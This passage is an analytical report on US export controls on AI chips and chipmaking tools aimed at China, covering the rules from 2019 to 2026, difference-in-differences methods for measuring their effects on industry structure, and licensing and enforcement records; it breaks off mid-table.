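# Measuring the Effects of AI Export Controls on Industry Structure over Time

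## The export rules and the outcomes they are meant to change

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and to the machines that make those chips. It also issued controls on AI models themselves but never enforced them. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules.

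Washington intends the export rules to keep American and allied firms ahead in advanced chips and AI, and to make Chinese firms advance more slowly than they otherwise would. Whether that has happened is hard to measure, partly because China had adopted its own plan for the chip industry eight years before the first broad American chip rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that Beijing's 2014 national policy called for a world-leading chip industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030.

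### The chip supply chain

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, design an AI chip by laying out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Much of this software comes from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. Nvidia and AMD own no factories for these chips, so they send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan.

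At the foundry, machines deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, project the circuit pattern onto it with light (photolithography) and etch away the unwanted material. They repeat these steps for dozens of layers. Each generation of this process, or "node", has a label in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser chip. Few companies can build the machines. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns. American firms such as Applied Materials and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply much of the equipment for the other steps.

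The processor also needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC does much of this work, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms (OSATs) do some of the rest.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says chip controls are possible because the United States and a few allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them. China has companies at most of the steps. Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, SMIC runs foundries, CXMT is trying to make HBM and AMEC builds chipmaking tools. China is furthest behind in tools. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Dutch refusal to export EUV machines should in principle prevent China from making chips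 at the two- and three-nanometre nodes. The United States and its allies depend on China for some materials, including gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and China has restricted exports of these in response.

### The legal instruments

The basic instrument is the licence requirement. BIS keeps a list of controlled technologies, and anyone who wants to ship a listed item to a covered destination must apply for a licence. Whether BIS grants one depends largely on its review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS will normally refuse, while under "case-by-case" review it weighs each application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 chip and changed only the presumption. A requirement can cover one country or, as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) attempted,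 nearly all of them.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets numerical limits for AI chips based on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area so that a designer cannot avoid the rule by selling many small chips. According to BIS, the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

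The Entity List names foreign firms and bodies that BIS considers a risk, and exports to them need a licence that BIS usually refuses. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates in May 2019, which meant that exporting them any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, required a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) explained that officials may refuse a licence where the sale would harm national security or foreign policy. But a listing is seldom a complete ban. The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance for SMIC restricts technology below the 10-nanometre node but not at 14 nanometres and above, and that the guidance for Huawei covers 5G but not 4G.

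A listing also applies only to the legal entity it names. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce.

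The foreign direct product rule gives the US control over items made abroad, such as in a Taiwanese factory, if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on American equipment. Advanced foundries routinely use American tools and design software, so the rule can cover nearly any advanced chip. In 2020, BIS applied it to any firm that made chips for Huawei with US technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to chipmaking tools, and the same package brought South Korean memory makers with plants in China under the controls.

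Under the de minimis rule, a product made abroad falls under US rules once controlled American components exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. BIS can also set the share at zero, as it did in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). There, a single covered American chip is enough to bring a foreign server under US rules if the exporter knows that the server will be used for a forbidden purpose.

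### The rules from 2019 to 2026

| Date | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | BIS put Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on the Entity List | Tighter |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS required licences for advanced AI chips (Nvidia's A100 and H100 among them) and for certain chipmaking tools, and widened the foreign direct product rule | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS reinforced the 2022 controls: new limits caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had built to pass the old ones | Tighter, with exemptions for some foreign-owned plants in China |
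| 2 December 2024 (published 5 December) | BIS restricted HBM and more chipmaking tools and extended the foreign direct product rule; a companion rule listed 140 more entities | Tighter |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a near-worldwide licensing system for AI chips with a control on some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | BIS required a licence for Nvidia's H20, the chip for China that followed the H800 | Tighter |
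| 13 May 2025 | BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | BIS cleared sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government | Looser |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS extended Entity List controls to affiliates, then suspended the extension from 10 November | Tighter, then looser |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China | Looser |
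| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricted remote access to AI chips, added licence requirements for five countries and narrowed the options for foundries | Tighter |

The Diffusion Rule had the widest reach of these rules and the least legal effect. It sorted countries into three tiers: the United States and 18 partner countries needed no licences, China, Russia and North Korea faced refusal, and most other countries would have received chips under caps on total computing power. It also controlled the weights (the numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal two days earlier. The formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule, so for eighteen months firms had to plan around a rule that remained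 in the regulations but was not enforced.

The H20 decisions are hard to date because BIS dealt with Nvidia directly and published no rule. The Congressional Research Service dates the first H20 control to May 2025 in one table, but cites an Nvidia securities filing of 9 April for the same requirement. It dates the approval to July in one place and August in another. A month's uncertainty can ruin a study of share prices, though it matters little for a study of factory construction.

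The January 2026 rule attached conditions to exports of the H200. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, and its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. A Chinese company may get case-by-case review for a data centre in China, while the same company's data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

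The November 2026 rule dealt with a gap that BIS had opened. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the agency held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore train models in a country such as Malaysia on chips that it could not have bought for use at home. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. BIS reviews applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems,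 such as those of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user, usually through a third country). Buyers with a US headquarters or US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export rules.

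Its third part concerns foundries. Huawei had obtained Ascend chips from TSMC through design firms acting as fronts. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded with checks for foundries and packagers. An advanced logic chip from an unvetted designer is now presumed to be a controlled data-centre chip until the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs licences. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) reported for a South Korean trade paper that the change closes most of a fast track for orders from third-country designers, with consequences for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

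Parts of the rule may change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. BIS normally drafts its own rules, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one.

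The controls are therefore not a single policy whose effects can be measured. The rules tightened from 2019 to early 2025, moved in both directions during 2025, loosened for one class of chip in January 2026 and tightened for rented computing in November. A Chinese firm that ordered chips in September 2025 faced different rules from one that ordered in May. Firms also act on the rules they expect. BIS takes time to write a rule and sometimes lets sales continue for a while under general licences, so buyers can stockpile. If imports jump before a rule and slump after it, buyers may have made the same purchases a few months early.

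BIS also changes the rules in response to events that researchers would like to treat as results of those rules. It wrote the October 2023 limits because Nvidia had designed chips around the old ones. In July 2025 it dropped a licence requirement for EDA software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Chinese restrictions can affect sales too. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 just as Washington allowed its export, and in September 2025 they effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip built for China. If Nvidia's Chinese sales fell after that, the American rules would be only one possible cause.

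### From a rule to a changed industry

An export rule has an effect only when officials and firms act on it. Enforcement outcomes are the actions officials take under the rule, such as refusing licences, making checks, seizing goods and imposing penalties. In July 2025, for example, Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales of EDA tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution on the Entity List.

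An access effect is a change in what controlled buyers can obtain, whether by purchase, smuggling or rental. After the October 2022 rule, Chinese customers could no longer legally buy the A100 and H100. Nvidia instead offered them the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. This reduced access much less than a complete ban would have, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

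A structural effect is a lasting change in who makes, buys and supplies chips and AI systems, and in what they can make. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, eighteen months after BIS added Huawei to the Entity List. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying from American suppliers. China gained a separate competitor in phones, which was not the purpose of listing Huawei.

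Analysts can usually treat enforcement as early evidence and structure as late evidence, but these cases reversed that order, so each case needs its own dates. BIS listed the defence university in 2015, Cadence's sales ran until 2021 and the penalty came in 2025, ten years after the listing. The structural effect on Huawei took a year and a half. One outcome in the chain may also fail to produce the next. Before November 2026, BIS could refuse every application to ship H100s to China, and a Chinese developer could keep almost all its access by renting the same chips abroad.

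Industry structure itself needs a definition that someone can count. Market share is the most familiar measure, though the answer depends on whether one counts revenue, units or computing power. Concentration condenses all the shares into one number. The usual index, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market in which a foreign supplier holds 90 per cent and a domestic one 10 per cent scores 8,200. If controls force the foreign firm out and the domestic firm takes over the whole market, the index rises to 10,000. If three domestic firms end up with equal shares, it falls to about 3,300. The foreign supplier has lost the whole market in both cases, so concentration figures are of little use here without the firms' nationalities.

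Entry and exit show whether new firms are trying to fill the gap that a control leaves. Supplier links, meaning who buys from whom, show localisation (the replacement of foreign suppliers by domestic ones), often before market shares in the final product change. Technical capability is the hardest outcome to observe from outside, because it depends on whether a company can produce working chips consistently and in volume. A company may make one chip at an advanced node and still discard most of each wafer.

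### Two claims about the result

American officials mostly say that the controls preserve a lead. When the November 2026 rule appeared, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it "will help protect America's lead in the AI race". McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are critical to keeping that lead. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports a broader claim by BIS that controls and chip subsidies together form the most comprehensive and effective policy for security and American leadership. This claim is harder to test because a gain in American market share could come from the subsidies alone.

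The opposing claim is that controls build up a rival. Whitney (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that they have accelerated and enlarged Chinese efforts to "design out" American technology (find other sources for it), and that American technological leadership may suffer. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want the chip controls removed so that Chinese firms stay dependent on American suppliers. The obvious reply is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway and has restricted foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms caught up.

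Supporters and opponents of stricter rules sometimes use the same arguments and data. BIS justified its looser H200 policy of January 2026 as necessary to secure American leadership in AI, which is also the usual argument for stricter rules. American exports of chipmaking tools to China, not counting sales through third countries, rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021 and then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. Supporters can cite the fall as evidence that China went without tools, while opponents can cite it as evidence that American firms lost orders to other suppliers.

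Choosing between those readings requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. If controls preserve a lead, Chinese firms should be making fewer or worse advanced chips than they would have under the 2014 policy alone. If controls build up a rival, Chinese toolmakers and chip designers should be winning customers and closing technical gaps faster than they would have under that policy alone. Both could be true at different steps in the supply chain, or at the same step in different years.

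## How early effects are separated from later ones

Analysts cannot observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the American export controls in place since October 2022, so they have to estimate it from firms, products or countries that the controls did not affect. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

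### The basic comparison

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose Chinese suppliers hold 20 per cent of their home market for a chipmaking tool when Washington restricts its export, and 50 per cent three years later. The raw change is 30 percentage points. Over the same three years, their share of the market for a similar but unrestricted tool rises from 20 to 35 per cent. If the restricted tool would otherwise have followed the unrestricted one, Chinese suppliers would have reached 35 per cent anyway. The estimated effect of the rule is the other 15 points:

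$$\text{effect} = (Y^{\text{hit}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{hit}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}}) = (50-20)-(35-20) = 15$$

Here Y is the average outcome in each group. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this subtraction. The main one, "parallel trends", is that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The method also assumes that nobody reacts before the rule begins, and that the rule does not affect the comparison group.

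An event study repeats the calculation for each month or year before and after the rule, usually relative to the last period before it. The estimates after the rule show whether an effect appears at once, builds up or fades. The estimates before the rule should be close to zero, because the rule should have no effect before it exists. But Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a difference in trends, so estimates near zero before the rule do not prove that the trends were parallel.

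A short event study compares a company's share price in the days around an announcement with what the wider market would predict. *Navigating Geopolitical Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli) reports that the shares of affected American suppliers fall immediately after a control. The method needs days with little other news. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes a week in November 2026 when Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia held an earnings call, and its acting chief executive announced the end of H200 sales in China, a week after the previous chief executive had left. A share-price study could not isolate the effect of the rules in that week.

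### Rules that arrive in waves

The simple formula has one period before the controls and one after, but BIS keeps adding firms to the Entity List. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, count 204 Chinese additions in 2020, 183 in 2023 and 308 in 2024.

For years, when a rule reached firms at different dates, economists pooled the data in one regression. It included a baseline for each firm and a shock common to all firms in each year, and it estimated a single effect of being under the rule. The problem is that this regression partly compares firms newly under the rule with firms already under it.

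Another invented example shows how using already-listed firms for comparison can bias the estimate. BIS lists group A in 2019 and group B in 2022. Every firm starts with sales of 100, and listing lowers them by 10 each year, beginning with the year of listing. Unlisted firms stay at 100. In 2022, group B falls from 100 to 90 while group A falls from 70 to 60. Because both fall by 10, comparing group B with group A gives an estimated effect of zero. The correct effect is a loss of 10, which is the estimate when unlisted firms are used for comparison. If group A had fallen by 15 that year, the comparison with group A would have made listing appear to help group B.

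Econometricians call these "forbidden comparisons". They are most harmful to the study of late effects. Roth and colleagues show that the pooled regression often gives longer-run effects a negative weight, so a large late effect can move the overall estimate in the wrong direction.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each wave at each date. They call it the group-time average treatment effect:

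$$ATT(g,t) = E[\,Y_t(g) - Y_t(0) \mid G = g\,]$$

G is the period in which a rule first hits a firm. Y<sub>t</sub>(g) is the firm's outcome at time t if the rule first hits it at time g, and Y<sub>t</sub>(0) is its outcome at time t if no rule ever does. ATT(g,t) is the average effect at time t on firms first hit at time g. In the example, ATT(2019, 2019) is −10, ATT(2019, 2022) is −40 and ATT(2022, 2022) is −10.

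Since nobody observes Y<sub>t</sub>(0) for a listed firm, the estimate again comes from a subtraction:

$$ATT(g,t) = E[\,Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g\,] - E[\,Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not yet hit at } t\,]$$

Both changes run from g − 1, the last period before the wave, to t. The comparison group contains only firms that no rule has covered by t. Researchers can then average the results by years since listing, which gives an event study without forbidden comparisons.

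Even this average can confuse effects that appear late with effects specific to firms listed early. Albertson and colleagues apply the method to company accounts and report that listed firms' revenue is down 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five. Their data end in 2024, so the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020, while the one-year figure also includes the much larger waves since. Some of the difference may reflect which firms BIS listed early. A fairer comparison would follow the same firms from year one to year five, but this would exclude most of the sample.

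### Stockpiling

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese buyers normally import 100 machines a quarter but import 160 in the last quarter before a rule they expect.

| Quarter | Imports | Put into stock (−) or taken from it (+) | Available for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Last before the rule | 160 | −60 | 100 |
| First after | 60 | +30 | 90 |
| Second after | 60 | +30 | 90 |
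| Third after | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Imports fall by 100 machines, from 160 in the last quarter before the rule to 60 in the first quarter after it. That is 40 below the normal level of 100. Buyers cover 30 of those 40 from stock, so the rule reduces their supply by only 10 machines a quarter. The trade figures show this in the third quarter, when the stock has run out and imports settle at 90. If imports had stayed at 60, the lasting loss would have been 40 a quarter, but the figures for the first two quarters would have been the same.

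The 2025 paper *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* describes early reactions of this kind as contaminating the "before" period. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator includes one remedy, which is to move the baseline back to before anyone reacted. In the table, that means measuring from 100 instead of 160. But the analyst must know how early the buying began, and the two groups must have parallel trends over a longer period.

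If the start is uncertain, the analyst can report a range of estimates. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) does this by setting upper and lower limits on the early reaction, while also allowing the trends to differ. For example, an analyst who believed buyers had brought forward purchases of 40 to 60 machines would estimate normal imports at 100 to 120 and the first-quarter fall at 40 to 60.

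Something similar happened with real chipmaking tools in 2023, when Washington was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls and Chinese firms bought Dutch and Japanese machines while they still could. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's research service, find that China's tool imports from all countries nearly doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier, then eased during 2024. In their event study, other countries' tool exports to China rise only slightly in the first months after an American rule, then strongly after about eight months. They suggest that Chinese firms were rebuilding their supply relationships. Their data end in August 2024, nine months after the last rule they examine took effect, and prolonged stockpiling would look much the same over that period.

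### Other causes at the same time

China's industrial policy is the most persistent rival explanation. Made in China 2025, a plan released in 2015, aimed for domestic chips to supply 70 per cent of the Chinese market by 2025. The government's "Big Fund" for chips spent about $20 billion in its first phase, and a second phase of about $28 billion began in 2019. A factory that opened in 2023 had usually been planned before the October 2022 rule. Difference-in-differences removes this influence only if the money helps restricted and unrestricted products equally, which is doubtful because Beijing and Washington both target advanced chips and the tools to make them. In the first example, if state funds had favoured the restricted tool, some of the 15 points would be due to Beijing's policy.

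The United States also changed its own industrial policy just before it restricted exports. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip production, became law on 9 August 2022. BIS then restricted Nvidia's most powerful chips, and the broad chip rule followed on 7 October. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the act and the October rule as separate events in weekly data on software developers. But they are less than nine weeks apart, so any window of nine weeks or more after the act also includes the rule, and in annual data both fall in the same year. A new factory in Arizona could be a result of the subsidy, the loss of Chinese customers or neither.

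Demand for AI chips has grown so quickly that a supplier can lose a large market and still report record sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants fewer chip controls, puts global chip sales at $631 billion in 2024 and cites a projection of more than $1 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 8 per cent a year, so a company whose sales grew by 5 per cent a year would be losing market share. AI chips are also both the most restricted chips and the ones in most demand, so ordinary car chips, for example, are a poor comparison group for estimating how AI chip sales would have developed without the controls.

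One approach is to add another comparison. Bonnet and colleagues compare exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of unrestricted chip products to China. The first comparison accounts for a worldwide boom in a product, and the second for a general change in Chinese demand for chips. Neither accounts for a change in Chinese demand for the restricted products alone, which a subsidy programme or stockpiling would produce.

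Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips are a change of this kind, in the opposite direction. Washington made the H200 easier to license in January 2026, but Beijing did not let companies buy it until the summer. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that China was about to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of chips for training AI models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that by November hundreds of thousands of H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.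 According to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), Nvidia then stopped selling the chips to China, although Washington still permitted it.

China gained few additional chips after the United States relaxed its rules in January because Beijing limited purchases. An analyst who looked only at American rules could wrongly conclude that the controls had never made much difference to access. Comparing sales figures cannot show whether Beijing's limits are an indirect result of the American controls or a separate cause. That depends on whether Beijing acted because Washington had shown that it could cut off supply, or would have protected Huawei's chip business anyway.

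The American rules changed repeatedly, which makes it hard to say how strict the controls were. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the 2025 controls limited exportable chips to a performance level that Nvidia had passed in 2020. A later policy update raised the limit to a level passed in 2024. A study that records only whether a control exists would treat these two limits as the same.

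The ATT(g,t) method also assumes that once a firm is restricted, it stays restricted, and the H200 decision violated that assumption. The estimators in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) allow restrictions to tighten or loosen, and they compare groups that started under the same level of restriction. They help when a chip's status changes, but they help less with a firm such as Huawei, which faced a series of new rules between 2019 and 2023. A change at Huawei in 2023 could be a late effect of the first rule or an early effect of the last, and there is no comparison company that had a similar history but escaped the later rules.

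### Problems with the comparison group

Export controls also affect companies that they do not name. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues) finds that American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. This can make a comparison of listed and unlisted firms understate the effect of the controls. If listed firms lose 30 per cent of their suppliers and unlisted firms lose 10 per cent out of the same caution, the comparison gives an effect of 20 percentage points instead of 30. The comparison can also overstate the effect when customers leave a listed firm for an unlisted competitor, because it counts the shift twice, once as the listed firm's loss and once as the competitor's gain.

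BIS does not choose firms at random. The listed firms that Albertson and colleagues study had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing, against 142 million for the wider pool of unlisted firms. The method compares changes, so a difference in size alone need not matter, but large firms in strategic industries may also grow at a different rate. The researchers therefore gave more weight to unlisted firms that resembled the listed ones. Their closest comparison sample has average revenue of 578 million yuan.

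Weighting cannot help where officials act on information that is missing from the accounts. According to Bonnet and colleagues, one trigger for the 2023 tightening was SMIC's announcement that it could make advanced chips despite the earlier controls. If BIS tightens rules on firms that are about to advance, their later progress can make a control look harmless or even helpful. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) faces a similar problem with patents. The technologies Washington restricted were already the busiest areas of exchange between the two countries, and a study that ignores this will underestimate the damage.

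Of 1,227 listed Chinese firms, Albertson and colleagues found 660 in Moody's Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. Only 149 had enough years of data to use, including at least three after listing. They could not tell whether a missing firm had closed or had only stopped reporting. As they acknowledge, their finding that listing does not significantly weaken solvency therefore comes from firms that survived and kept publishing accounts. They also could not see whether listed firms had moved business to new sister companies, in which case the sales would count as lost even though the group still had them.

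Export controls can change what China discloses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions, and that in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. If that ranking were used to measure the effect of the October 2022 rule, Chinese supercomputing would appear to have stopped growing in the same year. The paper's own database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the estimated computing performance in China.

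### How long each indicator takes to move

Share prices can respond within hours, while a chip factory takes years to build. The timings below are approximate.

| Time to move | Indicator | What could be mistaken for an effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Share prices of American suppliers | Earnings reports and other company news |
| Days to weeks | New orders, cancelled shipments | A rush to buy before the deadline |
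| One to four quarters | Imports of controlled chips and tools | Buyers using up stock |
| One to four quarters | Which suppliers a Chinese firm buys from | Temporary substitutes |
| One to five years | Revenue and staff of listed firms | Firms missing from the accounts; differences between early and late waves |
| Two years or more | Domestic suppliers' market share | Industrial policy; Beijing's limits on imports |
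| Three years or more | New factories and reliable production at an advanced node | Projects that began before the rule |

An indicator near the top of the table cannot substitute for one near the bottom. For example, a fall in an American toolmaker's shares shows that investors expect lost sales, but not that a Chinese competitor will ever make a working replacement.

For the restricted tool, persuasive evidence of a late effect would show Chinese suppliers' shares of the two markets moving together until buyers began to prepare for the rule. A gap should then open after a plausible delay, since a chipmaker needs time to test a new machine before using it in production, and it should remain once the stockpiles are gone. The gap should be wider for tools that only American firms had supplied than for tools that Chinese buyers could still get from Japan. Tools controlled in a later wave should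 show a similar gap after the same length of time under control. A gap that closed after Washington lifted the rule would also be strong evidence, but one that stayed open would not count against an effect, because a factory that has switched suppliers may have no reason to switch back.

The gap also has to be larger than ordinary drift. Roth and colleagues describe methods that assume the trends diverge no more after a rule than they did before it. Suppose the two market shares had drifted apart by up to 2 points a year before the rule. After three years, drift could explain 6 points of a 15-point gap, so the rule would account for at least 9. By the eighth year, drift could explain 16 points, and a 15-point gap would no longer be evidence of any effect.

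## Official records of licensing and enforcement

A study of export controls has to establish when officials began to apply a rule and how strictly they applied it. The main evidence is government records of licence decisions, Entity List additions, inspections abroad, seizures, fines and prosecutions. These records are dated, and most appear long before any change in China's chip industry. But they cover only what officials did, so they omit smuggling that nobody caught.

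### Licences

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments. BIS then approves the application, refuses it or returns it without action, for example because the exporter did not need a licence. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide or to refer any dispute to the president, but some steps, such as a check on the buyer abroad, do not count toward the 90 days. An application that is still pending after a year counts as neither an approval nor a refusal, even though the buyer has gone without the chips for that year.

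The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict a policy is, because companies seldom apply when they expect to fail. In a hypothetical case, exporters file 20 applications under a presumption of denial and BIS refuses 18. After BIS moves to case-by-case review, they file 120 and BIS refuses 48. Refusals more than double even though the policy is looser. BIS made this kind of change for the H200 in January 2026. Approvals overstate access, because a licence permits a shipment that may never arrive. Many of the licensed H200s were still in Hong Kong in November 2026.

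Most details of licensing and enforcement are secret. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by private letter to one company, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Members of Congress can demand more information than the public can. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used a statutory power in July to require information from the administration about its enforcement of the AI chip controls.

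### Listings, inspections and penalties

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a firm by majority vote, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in a September rule, but removes one only by unanimous vote, so firms are easier to add than to remove. The committee also needs much less proof than a court does, and can list a firm for posing a risk without showing that it broke any rule.

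The number of additions depends heavily on foreign policy. Albertson and colleagues counted 308 Chinese additions in 2024. In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added another 70 entities, but only 42 were in China and 19 were in Pakistan (*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*). Faisal (2026) reports for Reuters, in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, that the seven firms BIS listed in November 2026 were the first since October 2025. The trade truce with China, during which BIS also suspended its rule on affiliates, is a more plausible reason for this thirteen-month gap than a lack of foreign firms that gave cause for a listing.

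In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. The visit may take place before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive, and it usually requires the host government's cooperation. American customs officers can also seize goods at American ports, but this doesn't reach servers built in one Asian country and shipped directly to another.

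The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published the latest official tally of prosecutions in a joint statement on 16 November. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth an alleged billions of dollars. The tally counts charges rather than convictions, and the departments gave no totals for end-use checks or seizures. The count also depends on the unit used, since an indictment of eight people for one shipment would add eight defendants but only one investigation.

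According to the same statement, monetary penalties were eighteen times their level under the Biden administration. The departments did not publish either total or say whether they were comparing yearly averages or a full term with part of one. The figure covers all export cases, not only those involving chips. A few large settlements can make up most of such a total, and they may punish old conduct. Cadence's 2025 penalty, for example, was for sales that ended in 2021.

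### Why a count of cases does not measure compliance

The number of recorded cases is the number of violations multiplied by the chance that officials detect each one:

$$C = V \times p$$

Here C is recorded cases, V is violations and p is the chance of detection. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Violations | Chance of detection | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
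| Smuggling doubles | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
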